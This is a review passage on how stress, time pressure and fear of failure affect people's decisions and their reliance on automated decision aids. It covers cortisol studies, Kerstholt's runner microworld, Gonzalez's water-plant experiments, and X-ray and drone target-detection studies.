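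*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, which Freund, Kruglanski and a colleague published in 1985, confirmed the earlier findings in three more experiments on first impressions. They created the fear of being wrong partly by varying how much a mistaken judgement would harm the person being judged. Kruglanski later grouped haste with other influences under "need for closure", a desire for a definite answer. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) divides the effects of this need into urgency, the tendency to settle on an answer quickly, and permanence, the tendency to hold on to it.

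This work counts against the claim that time pressure increases reliance by raising fear of failure, because haste and fear of being wrong had opposite effects. Haste should keep an operator who sees the aid's recommendation first closer to it. If the deadline also makes the operator more afraid of a mistake, that fear should move them further from the recommendation and partly cancel the effect of haste.

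A golf-putting experiment that compared several kinds of pressure also suggests that time pressure and social fear have different effects. A time limit made putting worse and reduced conscious control of the movement, while the threat of shame improved putting and increased conscious control. Putting is a physical skill, so the result may not extend to decisions, but it shows why researchers should not substitute a deadline for fear of embarrassment.

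### When stress and a time limit coincide

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, studied stress in a task with clear right answers. Their 42 participants, mostly university students, saw eight items, each with a weight and a value. They had to say whether any selection of the items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ, the weight limit is *c* and the target is *p*, the right answer is yes when there is a set of items *S* for which

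$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \le c \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in S} v_i \ge p$$

In one problem the weight limit was 80 kg and the target was $158. The items weighed 7, 8, 9, 21, 30, 32, 46 and 48 kg, and were worth $37, $14, $49, $18, $47, $7, $19 and $33 respectively. The answer is yes, because the five lightest items weigh 75 kg together and are worth $165. That is the best selection possible, so the target is only $7 below the maximum. Doroc and colleagues measured difficulty by dividing this gap by the total value of all the items:

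$$\text{gap} = \frac{|p - p^*|}{\sum v_i}$$

Here *p*\* is the best attainable value. This example was one of the hard problems, and its gap is 7/224, or about 0.03. Easy problems had gaps of about 0.10. People answered 90% of the easy problems correctly and 69% of the hard ones.

Participants solved 72 problems on each of two days, with up to 40 seconds to think about each problem. Before one session, they took the Trier Social Stress Test. They had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job, had their notes taken away, and gave the speech to two "experts" in lab coats who filmed them and showed no reaction. They then counted down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17. Before the other session, they talked about their hobbies with nobody watching and counted up in steps of 15.

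The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol rose clearly after the stress test. It related their results to the size of the rise:

| Outcome | Change for a one-standard-deviation rise in cortisol, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all problems | −1.7 | −3.1 to −0.3 |
| Accuracy when the full 40 seconds ran out | −4.5 | −6.9 to −2.0 |
| Accuracy on other problems | −0.7 | −2.0 to 0.7 |
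| Chance of using the full 40 seconds | +1.7 | 0.2 to 3.3 |

Doroc and colleagues had expected stress to do more harm on hard problems, but problem difficulty made no clear difference among the 27 participants. The effect of stress depended instead on whether participants ran out of time, which happened on 36% of trials.

Stress made people run out of time slightly more often, but this can account for only a small part of the errors. Accuracy was 13.6 points lower when people ran out of time, so doing so on an extra 1.7% of trials would reduce overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points, out of a total loss of 1.7. Most of the loss came from stressed people doing worse on the problems they could not finish.

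When time ran out, people with more cortisol were more likely to answer no. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) reports that on problems where the right answer was yes, stressed participants' accuracy fell from 83% to 57% when time ran out. In the calm session, it fell by only about seven points. "No" is a natural default for someone who has searched without finding a selection that works. A person with a decision aid has other defaults, such as accepting the recommendation or assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Stress might push people towards one of those, but the experiment offered no advice, so it can't show which.

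Eye tracking gave a hint about the cause. When time ran out under stress, people looked at more of the items but for less time on each visit, roughly as hypervigilance would predict. The finding about shorter looks did not hold up in a fuller statistical model.

The link with time pressure needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Doroc and colleagues noticed the pattern while analysing their results and had not registered the study's analyses in advance. More importantly, they randomised the order of the stress and calm sessions but not the time pressure, because everyone had the same 40-second limit in both. People choose how long to spend on a problem, and those who run out of time differ from those who do not. Two of the 27 participants used the full 40 seconds on more than 99% of their trials, which made up about a fifth of all the trials in which time ran out. They may simply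 have decided to use all the time available. Participants also ran out of time on hard problems whose correct answer was yes about four percentage points more often in the stress session than in the calm one. That difference could be chance, and the main model allowed for both difficulty and the correct answer. Doroc writes that follow-up studies are under way.

The study also provides little evidence about fear. The stress came from the speech and the arithmetic, not from the 40-second limit. The rise in cortisol was almost uncorrelated with how bad people said they felt (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and only weakly correlated with how stressed they said they were (0.11). Cortisol levels are therefore a poor guide to whether someone is afraid of failing.

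### Why fear could push people either way

Fear of failure gives an operator several reasons to leave a decision to an aid. Worry takes up attention the operator needs for checking the advice. Accepting the advice ends an unpleasant situation sooner. And if the decision turns out badly, it is easier for the operator to defend having followed the system than having overruled it.

Fear of failure also gives operators reasons to check advice more carefully. They may still have to answer for accepting bad advice, and missing an obvious machine error can look worse than making an honest mistake. Kruglanski and Freund's work suggests that people who fear being wrong may also consider alternatives for longer. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that performance pressure improved decisions with AI advice.

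The direction may depend on which mistake the operator fears more. Suppose there are two possible answers and the operator and the aid disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is right, *F* the expected blame for following wrong advice, and *O* the expected blame for overruling right advice. Following the advice carries an expected blame of (1 − *p*)*F*, and overruling it carries *pO*. The operator who wants to avoid blame should follow the advice when

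$$p > \frac{F}{F + O}$$

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the operator should follow the advice whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If following wrong advice brings twice as much blame as overruling right advice, the advice must be at least 67% likely to be right. If overruling right advice brings twice as much, 33% is enough. When advice is 60% likely to be right, an operator facing the first kind of unequal blame would overrule it, and an equally cautious operator facing the second would follow it.

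An operator with a minute to spare can respond to either fear by checking the data again, but one with three seconds has to risk blame for following the machine or for overruling it. Fear of failure could therefore make people check more under a loose time limit and defer to the machine more under a tight one, at least in organisations that punish people for overruling it.

### Stress with an AI partner

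Earlier research had found that people relied more on automation under time pressure. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, left time pressure out to test whether stress would have the same effect without it.

Their 80 participants were mostly active-duty military personnel at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and 63 of them were men. Half went through the Trier test and half through its mild version. Everyone then spent 100 rounds predicting whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3. In each round they gave an answer, saw an AI partner's answer, and then gave a final one. Two AI partners alternated every ten rounds. The experimenters described both as about 90% reliable, but one was right only 60% of the time. Correct answers earned everyone 40 cents, but only half the participants knew about the money.

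The stress test raised both cortisol and scores on a questionnaire about current anxiety. McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to increase reliance, which they measured by how often participants switched to the partner's answer after a disagreement. Participants switched more often to the better partner's answer, but stress had no significant effect on reliance overall. Stressed participants said they trusted both partners more, so a survey alone would have shown a change that did not appear in their behaviour.

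An effect appeared only among the men, and it was in the opposite direction. Stress reduced reliance on the better partner among men who did not know about the money, but made no difference among those who did. Stressed men who knew about the money relied on the better partner 27 percentage points more often than on the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who did not know.

This could mean that stress makes it harder to notice which machine is worth relying on, and that having a reason to care restores that ability. But the evidence is thin. Each group had only about 15 men, the main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the researchers analysed the men separately where their results differed from those of the whole sample. The study included only 17 women, too few to show whether men and women really differed.

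To earn the most, participants should have switched to their partner's answer every time they disagreed, even with the worse partner. They disagreed with the partners on 56% of rounds, which implies that they were right about half the time on their own, if their errors were independent of the partners' and spread evenly over the wrong answers. On those assumptions, the better partner was right in about 86% of disagreements. In disagreements with the worse partner, the partner was right about 50% of the time and the participant only 33%, and both were wrong in the rest. Reliance of 51 to 60% on the worse partner was therefore too low, although McGuire and Bernkopf treated it as a good match to that partner's 60% reliability. The stressed men who relied less on the better partner were also moving towards under-reliance.

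Participants under stress who knew about the money took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the delay as more careful thought before disagreeing with a machine. If they are right, a deadline would interfere with disagreeing more than with agreeing, as the aircraft experiments by Strickland and colleagues also suggest. But all these final answers took only a little over a second on average, so a hurried operator with several displays to read may behave differently.

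We cannot learn about fear of failure from the payment either, because McGuire and Bernkopf let people gain money but not lose it, to avoid adding another source of stress. The stress came from a speech that was already over. Checking a number sequence does not relieve distress about a bad speech in the way that checking a dispatch decision can relieve an operator's fear of sending the wrong vehicle.

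### Which studies measured fear of failure

The experiments that come closest to the proposed chain measured different things, and none of those in the table measured fear of failure itself:

| Study | What differed between conditions | Stress or feelings measured | Reliance on an aid measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maule, Hockey and Bdzola | Deadline or unlimited time | Anxiety, energy and general mood | No |
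| DeDonno and Demaree | Message that time was or was not sufficient | None | No |
| Montreal Imaging Stress Task | Time limit, failure and criticism together | Cortisol | No |
| Doroc and colleagues | Social stress, with the same time limit throughout | Cortisol, sweating, pupil size, negative feelings and self-rated stress | No |
| McGuire and Bernkopf | Social stress and knowledge of payment | Cortisol and current anxiety | Yes |

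Kruglanski and Freund came closest to isolating fear of failure, because they induced it separately from time pressure. Their participants judged people and quantities without an automated aid. None of these experiments tested whether time pressure affects reliance on automated advice through fear of failure.

Such a test would have to vary fear separately from time pressure, because a questionnaire about fear after a hurried task cannot separate their effects. If people with a short deadline reported more fear and followed more wrong advice, the fear might have caused the over-reliance, or both might have come from having no time to check. Researchers could, for instance, tell some participants that an expert will review their decisions, and give each group both short and long deadlines. They would also have to say which mistakes the expert will criticise, since a reviewer who looks only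 for accepted machine errors gives people a reason to reject even correct advice.

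## Simulated worlds that keep changing while people decide

In the stress experiments, people could run out of time, but the right answer stayed the same while they thought. To study decisions in which delay changes the problem, psychologists use microworlds, computer simulations of a system that a person has to control, such as a fire, a factory or a patient.

### How a microworld works

The computer keeps updating a model of the system, usually in real time. The participant sees some of the model's variables, decides whether to intervene, and watches what happens. As in Brehmer's forest fire, the system changes both on its own and in response to the participant's actions, so delaying a decision can make the situation worse.

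Gonzalez, in *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, contrasts decisions in these simulated worlds, called microworlds, with the usual experiment on choice, in which people read a description of the options and choose once. An emergency worker's options turn up one after another, without stated probabilities, and the worker learns what works by seeing the results. In a microworld, researchers can therefore observe when people choose to act and whether they correct their mistakes, neither of which they can see in a one-off choice.

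Kerstholt (1992), in *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, distinguishes the time pressure of a deadline set by the experimenter from the pressure that arises when a system is heading for a bad outcome. The experimenter can increase the second kind by making the system deteriorate faster. Under this kind of pressure, someone who reacts at the first sign of trouble has longer to think than someone who waits.

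Berndt Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner argued in 1993, according to the psychologist Funke, that microworlds come close to real tasks while still letting researchers control what varies. Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin (2005), in *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making*, accept that some loss of realism is unavoidable. It can also be hard to tell why people do badly. Many microworlds are complicated as well as changeable, so participants who cope well with change may still fail because they don't understand the system. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, add that poor control may come from the information on the screen rather than the user's limits.

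### Reacting too late when things get worse faster

Kerstholt kept the system simple for this reason. Participants watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness, which started at 100 at most. The runner collapsed if it fell to zero. A third of the declines came from dehydration, overheating or strain on the heart, and each cause needed its own treatment. The rest were harmless and reversed by themselves, at an average fitness of about 48. Fitness fell by 0.5, 1 or 2 points a second, so an untreated runner would go from 100 to zero in 200, 100 or 50 seconds.

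Participants could check for each cause by asking the runner or taking a measurement. Asking took two seconds, but the answer was useful only once fitness had fallen below about 60. Measuring took four seconds and always gave the true value. Checks and treatments both stopped the runner, and the participant who lost the least time won 50 guilders.

Kerstholt compared two extreme policies, assuming that a check takes 5 seconds and a treatment 10. Someone who checks at fitness levels of 75, 50 and 25 loses 13.3 seconds per decline on average. Someone who waits until 25, by which point every harmless decline has reversed, loses only 6.7 seconds. Waiting is safe at the slowest speed. At the fastest speed, only 12.5 seconds remain at that point, and a check plus a treatment needs 15, so every runner who is really ill collapses. The best plan is therefore to wait when fitness falls slowly and start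 checking early when it falls fast. (At the fastest speed, a third check at 25 would also come too late. But someone who had already ruled out two causes could treat the third without checking.)

The 20 students in the first experiment did not follow this plan. They chose treatments faster as the pressure rose, but started checking at about the same fitness level at every speed. If that level was about 55, Kerstholt's rough figure, they had 110 seconds left at the slowest speed and 27.5 at the fastest. Choosing treatments faster made up for only about 5 of the 82 seconds lost.

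The bonus may have encouraged this, since the surest way to save time was to ignore harmless declines. Kerstholt therefore ran a second experiment with another 20 students, who paid 5 guilders for a collapse and 0.25 or 0.50 for a check, and earned 2.50 for a correct treatment. These students did start checking earlier when fitness fell faster, but not early enough:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
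| Time from finding the cause to treating it, first experiment | 12.7 s | 11.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Same, second experiment | 13.3 s | 9.5 s | 8.7 s |
| Ill runners saved, first experiment | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Ill runners saved, second experiment | 97% | 87% | 76% |

Most collapses happened because people started checking too late. Haste did not make the doses less accurate. Kerstholt calculated that at the fastest speed, the early policy would have lost 0.17 guilders on average, while the students lost 1.18. If both figures are per decline, collapses account for about 0.60 guilders of the 1.01 difference. The rest must have come from buying more information than the early policy needed, or from wrong doses.

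The students' waiting was arguably reasonable, since they did not know how many declines were harmless and nobody told them how much they were earning. Most declines reversed after a short wait, so waiting looked sensible each time. The habit hurt their results only a little when fitness fell slowly, but a good deal when it fell fast.

Nobody in these experiments had an automated aid, but the runner's answers were a kind of advice, quick and sometimes misleading. In the first experiment, people asked the runner in 65 to 72% of their checks, and they did not reliably use this quicker source more when time was short. Time pressure did seem to affect what happened when they asked. At the fastest speed, about a third of the collapses followed a question asked too early, before the runner could feel anything wrong, while none of the collapses at the slowest speed had this cause. The problem involved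 only about six runners and almost disappeared in the second experiment, but it shows that an otherwise reliable source can be useless when consulted a few seconds too early.

### When there is time to correct a mistake

In *A comparison of decision making behaviour in a static and a dynamic task environment*, Kerstholt and Pieters (1994) gave 36 students the same diagnosis problem in a static or a dynamic form. The cause of a runner's decline was a temperature problem (10% of cases), a circulation problem (10%), a metabolism problem (30%) or a false alarm (50%). Students first spent up to two hours learning how likely each of four symptoms was under each cause. They could then ask about the symptoms for a small charge.

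In the moving version, 12 students watched a graph of fitness fall from 100 to zero in 16, 8 or 4 seconds. They could wait to see whether it recovered at 50, as it did in every false alarm, and could try a second treatment if the first failed. The other 24 saw no graph and had one attempt at a diagnosis while a bar filled over the same times.

With a 16-second limit, students in the moving version earned more than those in the still version, although they worked more slowly and seemed to use the symptoms less accurately. Carelessness did them little harm because they could correct their mistakes. With a four-second limit, students in both versions earned about the same. Earnings in the still version hardly changed with the time limit. Students in both versions worked faster under the shorter limit, asked for less information, and used what they had more accurately, which shows that a shorter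 limit can make people try harder.

However, time pressure made students worse at choosing useful information only when the situation was changing as they decided. The most useful first question was whether the runner felt sick, and the least useful was whether the runner felt tired. In the moving version, as the time shrank from 16 seconds to 4, the share of first questions about feeling sick fell from 36% to 17%, while the share about tiredness rose from 3% to 14%. In the still version, the share about feeling sick rose from 52% to 60%.

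Kerstholt and Pieters suspected that the moving version gave students two conflicting goals. Waiting would reveal a false alarm but used up half the available time, leaving two seconds at the fastest speed. Acting at once left more time for a second attempt but could mean paying for unnecessary questions and treatments.

The way the researchers measured accuracy may partly explain why it was lower in the moving version. They compared each student's choice with the most probable cause given the symptoms the student had asked about, but ignored what the graph showed. Suppose a student learns that the runner does not feel sick. The most probable cause is then a false alarm (64%), compared with 21% for a metabolism problem. If fitness then falls below 50, a false alarm is impossible and a metabolism problem becomes 60% likely. A student who treats the runner for a metabolism problem has then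 made the best choice, but is scored as having made a serious mistake.

People in the moving version could also have skipped the questions, tried a treatment and watched the graph. Kerstholt and Pieters cite earlier research in which people seldom did this, even when they were short of time. The option matters for automated advice because an operator who can undo an action can test a recommendation by following it. Wrong advice may then waste only a few seconds if the situation changes slowly, but if it changes quickly, there may be no time to try something else.

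### Practising at different speeds

Time pressure can also limit what people learn about a system. Gonzalez tested this with a simulated water purification plant. Water arrives at unpredictable times, and participants have to move it through a chain of tanks before a series of deadlines. Only five pumps can run at once, and a pump needs cleaning each time it is switched on or off, so every choice restricts the next few.

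In an experiment Gonzalez published in 2004, 33 students ran the plant on three consecutive days. One group completed six fast, 8-minute trials a day. The other completed two slow, 24-minute trials a day for the first two days, then switched to the fast trials on the third. On the third day, the students who had practised slowly did better, although they had completed only 4 trials beforehand, compared with 12 for the others.

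Gonzalez (2005), in *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, repeated the comparison with 51 students and added a third group, who practised slowly while watching gauges and answering radio calls. Everyone worked at the fast pace on the third day. Only the group that had practised slowly without these extra tasks improved significantly.

Students improved modestly, moving an average of 84% of the water on time during practice and 88% on the last day. Even after two days, they were not far ahead of a program that switched pumps on at random but never left one idle, which moved 83% on time. Among the students who practised slowly, those with lower scores on a reasoning test improved the most. Lerch (2002) likewise reported in *Learning and Cognitive Modeling in Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* that time pressure and heavy workload mainly hurt people who scored lower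 on such tests. Lerch helped to develop Gonzalez's experiments, so this support is not fully independent.

Gonzalez's explanation is that people control a changing system largely by remembering similar situations and what worked in them. At a slow pace they have time to consider more possible actions, so they build up more memories, and more varied ones. If this is right, operators who have only worked in a hurry may judge advice poorly, since they have fewer past cases to compare it with. This is still a guess, because neither experiment included an aid that recommended actions.

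### Support that takes attention away

Someone running a plant like this has to monitor and control it at the same time. Lerch and Harter (2001), in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, describe monitoring as keeping track of the important variables, and control as thinking of possible actions, comparing them and choosing one. Both draw on the same limited attention. An operator who stops watching the tanks to compare two plans may choose one that suits the tanks as they were half a minute ago.

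Lerch and Harter ran two studies to test whether people would decide better with more attention to spare, or with computer support for control. The support was feedback on past decisions, feedforward (guidance about what to do next), or both. Some kinds of support made performance worse.

A later experiment by Gonzalez, also published in 2005, shows more specifically which kinds of support help. Control participants saw only their overall results. A second group saw detailed results, a third watched a replay of their own trial, and a fourth watched a replay of a highly skilled participant's trial. Early in practice, the detailed results made people perform worse than the control group. Gonzalez attributes this to the time they spent reading the results, which left less time to consider other actions. On the second day, when nobody had support, only those who had watched the skilled participant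 did better than the control group.

The content of the support matters as well as the time it takes. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993), people managed simulated software projects. Those who saw only their results did poorly. Those given feedforward did better, and those given cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a task affect one another, did best. A software manager can probably stop to read an explanation more easily than someone operating pumps.

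Written advice from a human expert had weaker effects in a battle game. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario* (2006), Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger gave some novices ten tips from an army officer to read before each of ten battles. The tips did not reliably help them win or predict the result, although by the second half of the session they were winning faster than novices without the tips. With nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The players also did not have to read the tips while fighting.

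An aid that recommends actions could ease this competition for attention or make it worse. It can take over some of the control work, which leaves the operator more time to watch the system. But the operator also has to monitor the aid and read and judge its recommendations. Hodgetts and colleagues (2015), who studied two support tools in a simulated naval air battle, argue that researchers should measure how such a tool affects the whole task, not just the part it was designed to improve. An aid that makes each diagnosis more accurate could still be harmful by that standard if the operator misses the next emergency while reading.

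### Automated advice during linked decisions

Few researchers have added an automated adviser to a series of linked decisions. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which people made decisions in interdependent stages while seeing an aid's output. They mostly combined the evidence sensibly, but weighted the aid by how accurate they believed it was, which was not necessarily its true accuracy. They had largely made up their minds in the first stage, and using the aid usually slowed their decisions. The abstract mentions no comparison of longer and shorter time limits.

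Early commitment would be a problem in a system where the evidence improves later, because an operator who stopped listening to the aid at the first stage might miss a correction at the third. The extra time also matters. When a situation is getting worse, an aid has to improve the decision enough to make up for the delay.

By contrast, people decided sooner with the ship-spotting aid that Patton and colleagues tested. Their 126 online participants made an average of 15.9 moves before naming a suspect with the aid and 20.0 without it. This aid highlighted a single ship, which gave people an obvious place to look. An aid is more likely to slow people down when they must weigh its output against separate information of their own. Accuracy was 75% with the aid and about 50% without it. The aid itself was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it.

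They agreed with the aid's choice of ship on 87% of trials overall, and on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. Patton and colleagues read the lower figure as a sign that people were not following blindly. It still represents a lot of over-reliance. Someone who ignored the aid, picked the right ship half the time and spread their errors evenly over the other five would have agreed with a wrong recommendation on only about 10% of trials. The figures imply that people accepted right advice about 89% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.7. That is weak discrimination for people who had as long as they liked. (Some of the agreement may be innocent, since a harmless ship that happened to move like a hunter could fool both the person and the aid.)

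When Patton and colleagues took the aid away for the last two trials, participants did worse than they had before using it, so the aid had apparently not freed them to learn the task. Half of the participants had seen a sentence explaining each recommendation, but the explanations did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. These participants read the first explanation, judging by a pause of about half a second, but may have found it hard to use while also remembering how six ships had moved.

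Patton and colleagues did not vary time, but their experiment suggests one way time pressure could matter. The aid grew more reliable as it collected evidence. In simulations with three simple ways of steering, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves, and most people stopped well before then. A time limit that made them stop even sooner would give them worse advice. Over-reliance could then rise even if people were no more willing to follow the aid than before, because more of its recommendations would be wrong.

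### Why results from one-off tasks may not carry over

None of these experiments combined variation in the time available, automated advice and a situation that changed by itself. Kerstholt varied the speed but gave no automated advice, and Patton and colleagues gave advice in a simulated world that changed only when the participant moved. Simulations of military work, such as strike planning and vehicle management, come closer to combining all three. Most other evidence on hurried people and automated advice comes from separate decisions about problems that do not change, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to changing ones.

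In a one-off task, checking correct advice only takes time, but when the situation keeps changing, the delay can make the advice wrong. In the earlier forest fire example, an aid that assumes the units leave at once would recommend enough of them for 40 hectares. A chief who spends five minutes checking this recommendation before accepting it sends too few units, because the fire will cover 50 hectares when they arrive. A hurried chief who accepted it immediately would have done better. A researcher who scored the advice by whether it was right when it appeared would count both chiefs as relying on it appropriately.

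Errors can also build on one another. Suppose an operator handles 90% of recommendations correctly and time pressure lowers this to 85%. Over ten separate decisions, the operator makes 1.5 mistakes on average instead of 1. If the ten decisions are linked and any mistake ruins the outcome, the chance of success falls from 35% to 20%. In most real tasks, though, people can notice and repair a mistake. If the operator repairs half the mistakes in time, a 90% success rate per decision gives a 60% chance of a good outcome. But Kerstholt and Pieters found that the advantage of being able to make corrections disappeared at the fastest speed they tested. Time pressure may therefore do more damage in linked decisions than experiments on single decisions suggest, because it causes mistakes and leaves no time to correct them.

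People in these simulations can also wait, which most experiments on advice do not allow. In the vehicle task, a missing answer counted as wrong. In a real control room, an operator might reasonably watch for another minute to see whether the problem goes away or the aid changes its recommendation. If operators rarely accept advice early, they may be waiting for more information rather than distrusting the aid.

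Waiting can cause over-reliance later. If operators resemble Kerstholt's students, they will consult the aid at about the same point in a decline, regardless of its speed. They would still have time to check the aid's recommendation in a slow decline, but in a fast one they might have to accept it unchecked or do nothing. They would then follow more wrong advice, even without trusting the aid more than before.

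## Experiments with aids that flag a target or a match

In these experiments, people use an aid to search an X-ray for a weapon or decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each trial is a single decision about an unchanging picture. Researchers can set the aid's accuracy exactly and repeat the task many times, varying the viewing time. The experiments therefore offer some of the clearest evidence on whether people defer to an aid more when hurried, although their results conflict.

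### Finding targets in drone images

Much of the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on automated aids comes from the psychologist Stephen Rice, who began a series of experiments with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

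Some invented numbers show how people can do better with less time to look. Suppose a person working alone is right 85% of the time when unhurried and 70% when hurried, and that the aid's errors are independent of the person's. When the two disagree, the person follows the aid 50% of the time if unhurried and 95% if hurried.

| Aid's accuracy | Person and aid together, unhurried | Person and aid together, hurried |
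|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| 60% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

With the 95% accurate aid, time pressure lowers the person's own accuracy by 15 points but improves the final decisions by almost 4 points, because without time pressure the person was overruling advice that was nearly always right. With the 60% accurate aid, the same increase in deference to the aid makes the final decisions 12 points worse.

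Rice and Keller reported the benefit of time pressure in another 2009 experiment. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it would have, or better.

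This is better evidence of deference than a high agreement rate. Time pressure makes people less accurate, so their own answers should match a good aid's less often. In the invented example, the person's own answer matches the 95% aid's 81.5% of the time without time pressure and 68% under it. If people under time pressure still end up as accurate as the aid, they are probably deferring to it more often when their own answer differs.

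Rice and David Trafimow offered an explanation in the title of a later paper, *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012). The heuristic is to go along with the aid when time is short. People who overrule a 95% accurate aid in some disagreements, with little idea of when it is wrong, lose right answers that they would have kept by following it every time.

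Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that complying with the aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense because a person who can spot the target at a glance makes few mistakes for the aid to correct.

People can also keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Four groups covered every combination of hurried and unhurried sessions. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were still short of time, because they kept complying even when they had time to overrule the aid. The effect of time pressure may therefore come partly from learning that the aid is reliable, which people with more time never find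 out because they keep overruling it.

This complicates experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure. If people carry a habit of following the aid from the hurried trials into the unhurried ones, the two conditions will look more alike than they would in separate groups. Balancing the order of the conditions does not remove the problem. The habit could also be dangerous if an aid became less reliable after people had learned to follow it, though the students' aid stayed equally good throughout.

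A more elaborate drone simulation gave less clear results. In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) had 24 students check images while also dealing with intruding aircraft, route changes and warning lights. An aid had drawn red boxes around supposed targets in the images, and it was right either 80% or 40% of the time. The students had 5 or 10 seconds per image. With the 80% aid, average accuracy was 85.5% at 5 seconds and 77.8% at 10 seconds. With the 40% aid, it was 84.9% at 5 seconds and 86.0% at 10 seconds.

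The first pair of figures resembles Rice's result but supports it only weakly. Each student saw only ten images in each condition, so one image could change a score by ten points. The system also accepted the aid's boxes automatically if a student ran out of time, so a missed deadline looked the same as a decision to comply. And the 5-second limit may not have created much time pressure, because students took only about 2.4 seconds per image under it and 2.5 to 2.8 seconds under the 10-second limit. They were about 85% accurate with an aid that was wrong more often than right, so they were clearly checking the boxes.

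### Advice before or after the search

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, did not find the improvement that Rice had reported. They had people search luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. People worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. In the first experiment, people saw the advice before they inspected the X-ray. In the second, they inspected the X-ray first, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

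Time pressure made people less accurate with or without an aid when the advice came first, but it harmed only people without an aid when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure did not improve the overall results in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The anchoring theory predicts that time pressure increases reliance on advice when the advice comes first. With a highly reliable aid, that extra reliance should have protected people from the effects of hurrying, but it did not. Perhaps they spent all their time checking the advice and then trusted what they had seen. When the advice came second, they already had an answer and probably some sense of how uncertain it was, so they could use the advice to correct it.

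The theory that people keep their first answer seems to predict the opposite, because late advice should be the easiest to ignore. But this prediction depends on the time limit still applying when the advice arrives. Rieger and Manzey limited the time for looking at the X-ray, but apparently not the time for taking in the advice. An operator who must inspect an image, read the advice and respond within 4.5 seconds might well ignore the advice.

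The comparison has two weaknesses. It is between two experiments, which may have differed in more than the order of advice. And in the second experiment, even the low-reliability aid removed the harm from time pressure, which would be surprising if hurried people had simply deferred more to the aid. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure only if people assess the case first. That fits their own experiments, but applying it to every task would be risky.

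An aid can reduce the effect of time pressure on accuracy even if hurried people are no more willing to follow it. Suppose the invented person whose accuracy falls from 85% to 70% now follows a 95% accurate aid in 80% of disagreements, hurried or not. Together they are right 93% of the time without hurry and 90% with it. The aid cuts the loss from 15 points to 3, although hurry has not changed the person's willingness to follow it. So when an experiment finds that hurry stops reducing accuracy once people have an aid, we cannot conclude that hurry made them rely on it more.

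### How much people look before they decide

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, directly measured how much participants checked before deciding, which accuracy alone does not show. Participants saw a whole X-ray of a bag for a fifth of a second before the computer greyed it out. They then moved a small window over it with the mouse, uncovering about 6% of the picture at a time, and decided whether the bag contained a gun or a knife.

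The analysis covered 45 people without screening experience. Some had 5 seconds per bag and the others had 10. Everyone did half of the 240 trials alone and half with an aid. The aid's verdict appeared before the X-ray and stayed on the screen during the search. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 85% of the time.

People with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of bags and people with 5 seconds on 83.7%. The shorter limit reduced accuracy more on bags that contained a weapon (by 9.4 points) than on safe ones (by 4.0 points), partly because hurried people stopped searching before they reached the weapon. The scoring may also have contributed, since an unanswered bag counted as safe. Some of the apparent increase in reluctance to report a weapon may therefore be due to people running out of time.

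With the 10-second limit, people took about 3 seconds on average to find a weapon and about 6.5 seconds to clear a safe bag. A 5-second limit was therefore long enough for a typical search that found a weapon but too short to clear a typical safe bag. It also affected slow searchers more than quick ones. Some researchers avoid this by basing each person's limit on how fast they are without one, as *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* explains.

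The aid led people to stop searching safe bags earlier and uncover less of the picture. Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction between time pressure and the aid for accuracy, speed or the amount searched, and concluded that they had no evidence that people depended on the aid more under time pressure.

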